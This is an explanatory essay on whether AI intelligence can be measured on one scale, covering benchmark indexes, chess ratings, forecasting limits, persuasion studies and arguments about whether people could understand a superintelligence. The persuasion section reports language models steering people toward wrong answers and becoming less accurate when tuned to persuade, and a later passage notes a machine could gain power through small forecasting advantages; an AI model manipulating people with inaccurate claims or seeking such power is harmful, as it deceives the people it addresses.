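Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus an unrelated remainder with a standard deviation of 1. Across models from the smallest to the largest, general ability might have a standard deviation of 3, and any two tests would correlate at 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. Among the best models of a single year, the standard deviation might be only 0.5, and the correlation would be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The same tests would then be good for ranking old and new models together but poor for choosing between leading models for a particular job.

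### How capability indexes work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and that the model's expected share of correct answers is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right. Chess ratings use a similar formula. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, because models that took two benchmarks link the two together.

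With *α* at 0.2 and a benchmark of difficulty 160, a model at 164 would score 69 percent and a model at 166 would score 77 percent. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, both would score more than 99.8 percent. Easy benchmarks stop separating the best models, so Epoch has to keep adding harder ones.

If the formula fitted perfectly, equal gaps on the index would have equal meaning, as on an interval scale, which is not true of intelligence test scores. A lead of two points would multiply the odds of a correct answer on this benchmark by about 1.5 anywhere on the scale. But giving each model a single capability implies that every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, apart from chance. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this does not hold among the top models. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but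 trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a company choosing between them for programming would pick the one with the lower overall score.

An index depends on its choice of tasks as much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on its choice of reference machine. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize other broad benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their index covers 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This choice is reasonable for an investor but less so for a city council. The index ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they call the model bad at software engineering.

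Even carefully chosen benchmarks can be a poor measure of how useful a model is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Their designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without regard to what people can do. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

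Epoch therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of the six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly tied on the index. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

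The tasks come from one small organization, and the gap between the two models might be narrower or reversed on tasks from other organizations. But 17 points is a large difference for an index not to reflect. Choosing what to study and noticing what matters are hard to grade automatically, so benchmarks rarely test them.

### Failures on easy questions

Average scores also don't show how a model's failures are distributed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which differ only in details like names or layout. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers then gave credit for a family only if a model answered all four versions correctly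 four times each. The same five models averaged 86 percent by that standard.

The failures behind this drop must be concentrated in particular questions or families rather than spread at random. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. A model that always failed the same 16 questions, each in a different family, and no others would score 97 percent on single tries and 88 percent on families. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

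The results also don't show that people would do better. Individual people answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, working with pen and paper and usually taking about a minute. This figure can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people had solved it, which favored people, and at least one earlier model had got it wrong, which worked against models. They also didn't ask any one person the same question four times, so nobody knows how consistent people would be.

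Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses the term for a model that nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer but still falls well short in places. Mollick thinks simple errors no longer explain these gaps, which makes them harder to describe. People have uneven profiles too, but we are used to them. An employer can assume that a good accountant can count the mugs in a photograph, but has to check whether a model can.

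### Crane's objection and Genewein's continuum

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues that the search for a scale rests on a mistake, because intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. To call an action intelligent is to judge that someone did it well, and the standard depends on the situation. Someone may reason badly about mathematics but understand other people unusually well. Crane doesn't think there is a hidden quantity behind these judgments for science to discover, and he regards the use of "intelligence" for IQ scores as a narrow stipulation. He concludes that no single scale could run from a bacterium to a brilliant philosopher, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

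Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a related complaint about people who build AI. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is simply what the tests test. Brock thinks nobody has since justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock has a strong case here. An ordinal scale only gives a ranking, so one could just as well rescore intelligence to grow in proportion to resources, and Altman's statement has a definite meaning only for a particular score.

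Crane's argument is weaker against superintelligence, because evaluative concepts can still allow comparisons. Judging a chess move or a medical diagnosis is also evaluative, yet some players and doctors are clearly better than others. Crane accepts that researchers can study what human cognitive capacities are. If a machine exceeded people in every one of them, it would hardly matter whether those capacities added up to a single quantity.

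Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, argue the opposite in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They describe a continuum of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence to AIXI. They base this continuum on the Legg–Hutter score, though they do not use the score literally. They see little reason for progress to stop near the human level, because digital systems can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory and share what they learn through exact copies. They accept that real systems may have more uneven abilities than people. Genewein also refers to a "continuum of general intelligence" in *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute.

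Their argument depends less on the continuum than it seems to. They define superintelligence as superhuman ability in virtually all tasks and domains that interest people, which means comparing a system with people task by task. A system that met this definition would rank above people on any scale that gave little weight to the few exceptions. The choice of reference machine would not matter either, since the definition leaves out the strange environments that Leike and Hutter used.

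Comparing a superintelligence with people requires a fixed human standard, because people can do more with better tools and schooling. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. To rule this out, they imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to outperform such groups reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody can run this test, but it compares results and time, which people can measure without first agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

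## Chess, forecasting and the room above human performance

The room above human performance on a task is the distance between the best human results and the best possible results. It may be small or large, and it limits how far even a superintelligence could outperform people on that task. Yudkowsky thinks the room is enormous for intelligence as a whole. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end, and extends it far to the right.

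He argues that any two people have the same brain parts with minor adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both in design. He adds that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over the meat, so it is remarkable that Einstein could do physics with one. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

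Similar designs can perform very differently, though. A mouse also has a cerebellum and a hippocampus, so by the same argument it is close to Einstein too. Distances on the line have no meaning without a unit. One possible unit is how long machines take to improve from one level to another. If the human range is tiny, a steadily improving machine should pass from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest very quickly.

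### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, collected data on how long this took in several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
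| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

Of the fields where machines have been compared with people, chess has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played like a human beginner in 1957. The group dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka received a higher rating than any person has ever had. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory, because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall.

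The rating for 1957 comes from a diagram without a source, but later ratings are better documented. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list on which the best program had 1631 points in 1984, roughly the level of a good club player, and passed the human champions by 2005. Programs therefore took about two decades to cross just the upper part of the human range.

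These figures are evidence against a tiny human range, but Yudkowsky has a reasonable reply. Most of the difference between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, while his village idiot and Einstein differ in ability. If everyone trained at chess for years, the human range would be narrower and machines would have crossed it faster. The crossing time also depends on how much money and computing power people invest. In mathematics, language models went from struggling with grade-school word problems in 2021 to proving famous open theorems in 2026. Crossing times therefore do not settle how wide the human range is. Progress can still continue above that range, since the best chess program gained about 650 more points between 2006 and 2020.

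### What a chess rating measures

Chess ratings use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed. A player's score in a game is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *D* points, the player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. A player who is 800 points behind has a *D* of −800 and an expected score of 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent.

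ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, at 2804 in December 2026. In May, CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its list for fast games. If the two numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would be about 0.3 percent, or one draw in roughly 150 games. Programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19.

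A human beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and Carlsen's record, set in 2014, is 2882. On this scale, the best human result is about 70 percent of the way from a beginner to Stockfish 17.1, which is closer to Hofstadter's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

But a rating only describes results among particular opponents. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, and the programs on CCRL's list play one another, not people. The same program can therefore have very different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, for two variants of chess that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. For the same reason, the fall in Carlsen's rating since 2014 does not show whether he has become weaker or his rivals have become stronger.

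Good results against the usual opponents can also hide weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

Chess programs and humans can be compared by thinking time, without joining two rating lists. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours.

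### Draws and the ceiling on ratings

Most experts believe that a chess game between two perfect players would end in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect player could win only when the opponent made a serious mistake. A player who drew a fraction *d* of games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest would average *d*/2 points per game, and the Elo formula converts that score into a rating gap.

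| Share of games drawn against a perfect player | Score | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 800 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 3 |

A chess program that drew 90 percent of its games against a perfect player could gain almost no more rating from games with that opponent, even if its understanding of positions could still improve a lot. Nobody knows how close Stockfish is to this limit.

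Draws narrow the rating gaps between chess programs. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a test in which a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other programs, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Without the draws, its score would be 87 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points. The online discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, held among testers, describes such a rating based only on wins and losses. It also mentions making draws rarer by starting games from positions in which one side is close to winning. The size of the gap between two programs depends on such choices, so the Elo scale cannot give a single figure for the room above human play.

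### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program might beat people at chess because it calculates further or because it has learned things about the game that they have not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, which had learned chess from the rules alone, as its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. They tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best players, as described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

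AlphaZero's neural network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they could write as another list, *v*. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the internal numbers along the best line of play, *z*<sup>+</sup>, with those along a worse line, *z*<sup>−</sup>. They then searched for the simplest *v* that satisfied

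*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at every step, so that more of the idea was present in the better line. When a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or familiar. To remove the useless ones, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each direction and checked whether it improved on new examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

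The four grandmasters had all held world titles. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
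| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did equally well on three and did worse on two. No comparison group studied other strong games, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment, with four players and about a hundred answers, shows only that such teaching may work.

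In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero moved it there too, but first used it to provoke a pawn into advancing. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade usually loses, but it worked here because the pawn's advance had exposed the enemy king. Human players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination breaks the rules of thumb they learn.

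Some of the room above human chess is therefore knowledge that people can acquire. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analyzes 2.8 million decisions by elite players and reports that AI has arguably improved human performance. Other knowledge may be harder to pass on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the center in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength.

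### Limits on weather forecasts

A chess position contains all the information a player needs, while a forecaster has to work with incomplete measurements of the world. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala considers the argument that this difference makes great intelligence much less useful. Small errors in the measurements grow until they swamp the forecast, so each additional day of forecasting requires many times as much data and computation.

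If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half, halving the error in the initial measurements would extend the useful forecast by only a day and a half, and making the measurements ten times as accurate would extend it by about five days. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations with detailed weather models that a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

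The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is also an absolute limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, together they could never add more than eight. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

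Machines have still improved some forecasts within that limit. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Weather forecasting as a whole has historically taken about a decade to gain one day. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30 percent at five days, but had done only about as well on storm strength.

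The two-week limit may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another DeepMind weather model, and obtained useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster would not have. Models like GraphCast may also fail to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which is the basis of Lorenz's argument.

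### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a poor guide to most of what people do. They think human experts are already close to the limit that chance imposes in many important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

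Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. If the event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

When an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent gets a Brier score of 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent gets 0.22. Knowing the exact chance improves the average score by only 0.01, and the remaining 0.21 is due to luck.

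But the chance depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may be a toss-up to a newspaper reader but nearly certain to someone with excellent private polls. The first term in the formula shrinks as a forecaster finds and uses more information. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore depends on how much useful information experts overlook.

Ordinary experts evidently did overlook a good deal. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock organized. In the first year, the best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored about 0.13 and other participants about 0.19, where lower is better. The superforecasters' forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Tetlock also reported that accuracy falls toward chance for political events three to five years away, so the room to improve on human forecasts probably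 shrinks for more distant events.

The most direct comparison with machines is ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that only uses questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a public tournament in the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants.

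These results were consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but models have improved a great deal since. Refuting the prediction would require a clear lead over good human teams, not just matching superforecasters, and the formula suggests that even a large advantage in judgment may appear as a small difference in scores.

### Persuasion

Machines already have an advantage in some tests of persuasion. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social issues with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that weren't ties. In another 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer quiz-takers toward right or wrong answers, and compared them with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded about 8 percentage points more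 often.

The quiz comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because people who followed bad advice lost part of a bonus. So it counts against their prediction. But the stakes were small, the human persuaders were not professionals, and the quiz-takers often had no firm opinion. Persuading someone to give away their savings would be a much harder test.

Other results suggest that better models bring diminishing returns. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest language models wrote single political messages that were hardly more persuasive than those of much smaller ones. The same group found more room for improvement in conversations, where special training and instructions made models considerably more persuasive. That study covered 19 models and nearly 77,000 British participants, and the most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 16 points on a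 100-point scale. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, so some of the gain may come from claims that an honest human expert would not make.

### What expertise consists of

Sotala divides expertise into two parts. One is a store of mental representations, which let an expert recognize a situation and know what matters in it. The other is mental simulation, which the expert uses to work out how an unfamiliar situation arose or what an action would lead to. He describes a firefighter who ordered his crew out of a house because the heat and the quiet did not fit an ordinary kitchen fire. The floor collapsed moments later, because the real fire was in a basement he had not known about. The firefighter had unconsciously compared the scene with similar fires he remembered.

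People build such representations through practice with prompt and clear feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 survey in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out.

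Experts can do badly either because the outcomes are unpredictable or because nobody tells them when they are wrong. If a stock's price is close to random, no machine can do much better than a broker. But if parole officers do badly for lack of feedback, a machine that learned from the records of a million released prisoners might find patterns that no officer could. Poor performance by experts therefore does not show that a task cannot be done better.

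Sotala argues that machines could improve on both parts of expertise. They could learn from more data and notice cues that people miss, and they could run many simulations at once. The superforecaster Bill Flack, for example, had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He investigated how long polonium stays detectable, then listed the ways it could have got into the body and considered how likely each was. A person has to work through such possibilities one at a time while keeping the whole problem in mind, but a machine could assign each one to a separate process and combine the results.

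Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still do substantially better than people. He argues convincingly that human experts fall short of those limits, but does not estimate by how much. Even a machine that researches a thousand possible courses of events may find that they all depend on a decision one politician has not yet made.

### Which tasks leave room

A task leaves much room above human performance when the available information is enough to identify much better choices, but people fail to find them. Both conditions are necessary. Any adult can learn the best moves in tic-tac-toe, so nobody can improve on a careful player. In roulette there are no better choices to find. Chess meets both conditions because everything is on the board and there are far more lines of play than a person can examine. Much of mathematics is similar.

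There is more room above human performance in tasks with many steps where one mistake can ruin the result, because a small advantage at each step compounds. Over 40 moves, a chess player with a 5 percent chance of a serious mistake on each move avoids serious mistakes in 13 percent of games. With a 1 percent chance, the figure is 67 percent. Designing a computer chip and carrying out a long proof have the same structure, while a single forecast of an election does not.

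Quick feedback, which helped AlphaGo Zero master Go in days, affects how soon a machine can surpass human performance but not how far above it a machine could eventually get.

There is little room above human performance when the outcome depends mostly on chance or on facts that nobody can observe in time. Persuasion is also limited because listeners can refuse to be moved or stop listening. But a small advantage in such tasks can be worth a great deal to anyone who can use it often. Someone who wins 52 percent of 10,000 independent even bets of one dollar can expect a profit of $400, and is almost certain to finish ahead. Markets and negotiations offer many such opportunities, so a machine could gain considerable power by forecasting only slightly better than the best people.

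## The argument that a human mind could in principle understand anything a greater mind can

A machine can outperform people without being beyond their understanding. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could not have beaten it, but they learned some of its ideas. Some scientists think people could understand the ideas of any mind. They argue from universality, a computer's ability to carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. If human brains have this ability, a greater mind might think faster and remember more, but people could still understand all of its thoughts. Other thinkers believe in cognitive closure, which means that a mind cannot, by its nature, grasp certain truths.

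### Why one computer can do the work of any other

The simplest kind of computing machine, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Each symbol it reads moves it from one state to another. It cannot check whether brackets close properly, as in ((())), if the string can be of any length, because it would have to store the number of open brackets. If it has ten states, at least two of the eleven possible counts from zero to ten, say four and seven, must leave it in the same state. If it accepts four closing brackets after four opening ones, it will also accept four after seven. A machine with more states would make the same mistake on longer strings.

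In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine without this limit, modeled on a clerk working with pencil and paper. A Turing machine also has a fixed number of states, but it can write symbols on a tape and read them again later, and the tape never runs out. A table lists what it does for each combination of state and symbol. For example, if it reads a 1 in state 3, it might write a 0, move left and go to state 5.

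Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can compute anything the others can. A table is a list of symbols, so one can write the table of any machine *M* on the tape, followed by *M*'s input. The universal machine records *M*'s current state. For each step of *M*, it looks up that state and the current symbol in the table, makes the listed change, and updates its record of the state. This takes the universal machine many steps for each of *M*'s, but it ends with the same result. Any computer that can run the universal machine can therefore run every other computer's programs, given enough time and memory.

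A Turing machine can solve problems that no finite automaton can, but nobody knows how to build a machine that surpasses a Turing machine in the same way. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and others defined computation in ways that looked different from Turing's, and mathematicians proved that all the definitions cover the same problems. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer could eventually solve every problem that a quantum computer can. Mathematicians can define stronger machines, such as one that receives the answers to a problem no Turing machine can solve, but nothing in known physics would supply those answers. The claim that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine is a version of the Church–Turing thesis. It is not a theorem, but the evidence for it is very good.

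### Aaronson's faster mind

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this result to minds. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson thought this was possible in principle, but he doubted that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared this to expecting machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. Computation has an upper limit, and every machine above a certain threshold can simulate every other. If the same is true of minds and people are above the threshold, a greater mind would be to us like a person who thinks much faster.

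He imagined a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as ours. In one day it would do about 27 years of human thinking. He wrote that we could still understand the history such minds made, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion."

This would be little help to anyone trying to keep up. In the 27 years a person spent following the machine's first day of thought, it would do another 270,000 years' worth. In an eighty-year life, a person could follow about three days of its thought. Aaronson later conjectured that for every AI that could exist there is some factor *k* such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI if it ran *k* times slower, and that *k* might be something like 10<sup>20</sup>. A person would then need about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe, to follow one second of the AI's thought. A difference in degree can therefore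 leave people as unable to follow a machine in practice as a difference in kind would.

In the same essay, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he says that he was wrong about the importance of AI and that the Singularity has already started. His argument about comprehension does not depend on his earlier forecast.

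### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to explain whatever can be explained. He told the science magazine Nautilus that by "people" he means any beings that can create explanations, including any on other planets. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he rejects the worry that machines might become to humans what humans are to insects. He writes that human brains can think anything a machine can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. In his view, the technology used to build a faster computer can also speed up human thought.

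In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, Patel asked Deutsch to explain this argument, and Deutsch divided it into a hardware part and a software part. The hardware part answered the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might have brains adapted to concepts beyond quantum mechanics that we couldn't grasp however much memory we added. Deutsch replied that any specialized part of a brain is itself a computer, connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals. He said that if someone were born without the part needed for love, an artificial device that sent the same signals could take its place.

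Universal hardware is not special, though. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with only 22 instructions, so a chimpanzee's billions of neurons could probably be wired to do as much. Deutsch himself thinks that someone who could rewire an ape's brain neuron by neuron could give it a human mind. But then universal hardware cannot be what separates people from apes, and having it does not show that people can understand anything a greater mind can. Deutsch also has to show that the software of human minds can create any explanation, and that better software could only run faster or hold more knowledge.

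Deutsch bases this argument on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all knowledge grows by guessing and then criticizing the guesses. He infers that any thinking being must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. Even if that is right, two minds that both guess and criticize could differ greatly in the guesses that occur to them. Deutsch also told the writer and podcaster Sam Harris that whatever the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge (Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*). If something were permitted but impossible to achieve, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and therefore a law itself. This is a reason to think that the world can be explained, but not that people can grasp every explanation, since electrons obey laws whether or not a chimpanzee can learn them.

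Patel objected that between 21 and 24 percent of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people often cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that so large a group cannot have defective brains. He said they lack certain knowledge and have not wanted to spend the long time needed to learn it, just as most English speakers will never learn Mandarin. The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel suggested, because about a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English, a third were 65 or older, and most had not finished high school.

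Patel's point about twins is harder to answer. Identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQ scores, which suggests that genes matter. Deutsch replied that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but it would take a lot of such treatment to make the scores so similar. Deutsch also doesn't need to deny that genes affect how fast people learn, since universality allows for differences in speed.

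Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch said that something like this had been true for most of human existence. He believes prehistoric people were as creative as we are, but their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that almost nobody invented anything. Henrich's model of skill loss offers a less sinister explanation, that small populations invent things but fail to keep them. Deutsch doubts that population has ever been the main factor, citing ancient Athens as a small place that made more progress than the rest of the world. On either account, people with brains like ours went for tens of thousands of years without science, so having a universal mind did not guarantee that people would use it to explain much.

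### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be far more intelligent than people. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system at many general tasks. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent." *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

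Aaronson's imagined person who thinks 10,000 times as fast is a speed superintelligence. Neither he nor Deutsch denies that such minds could exist, or that many minds together could outperform one. If their argument about quality is right, a person with enough extra time and memory could understand whatever a quality superintelligence understands.

Bostrom takes differences in the quality of intelligence seriously because brains contain specialized circuits. Some people of normal intelligence cannot recognize a melody because they lack the brain wiring for it, and thinking faster would not help them. There may likewise be talents that no human brain is wired for, and nobody would notice their absence.

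An idea that people could grasp only with new brain parts is beyond human minds as they are now. Deutsch could say, as he did about love, that a device could supply the missing circuit. But a chimpanzee with the right human circuits added to its brain could learn calculus too, and nobody takes this to mean that chimpanzees can understand calculus. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could achieve the same things. People might likewise eventually reach any idea by building or becoming something that can understand it.

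### Running a program without understanding it

Rogozhin's machine can also show why simulating a mind is not enough to understand it. Suppose a trainer shows a pigeon the machine's current state and symbol on a screen and teaches it which of 22 responses to make to each combination. Pigeons have learned to sort a thousand pictures, so a pigeon should be able to learn this. With an endless tape and an endless life, the pigeon could carry out any computation, including one that solves calculus problems or simulates Einstein's brain, but it would not understand calculus or relativity.

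A person is in much the same position with a large enough program. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. Someone who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 110,000 years for each one, and would end up understanding no better why the model produced it.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols he could not read. People outside might think the answers came from a native speaker, though Searle would not understand a word. He concluded that running a program never produces understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese even though the man inside does not.

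Aaronson dismisses Searle's conclusion, and he can do so without giving up his own argument. But the critics' reply to Searle, that the system understands even though the man does not, counts against the step from simulating a mind to understanding it. If the reply is right, a person who simulated a greater mind by hand would produce its understanding without sharing it. So someone can believe that machines think and still deny that we could understand everything they think.

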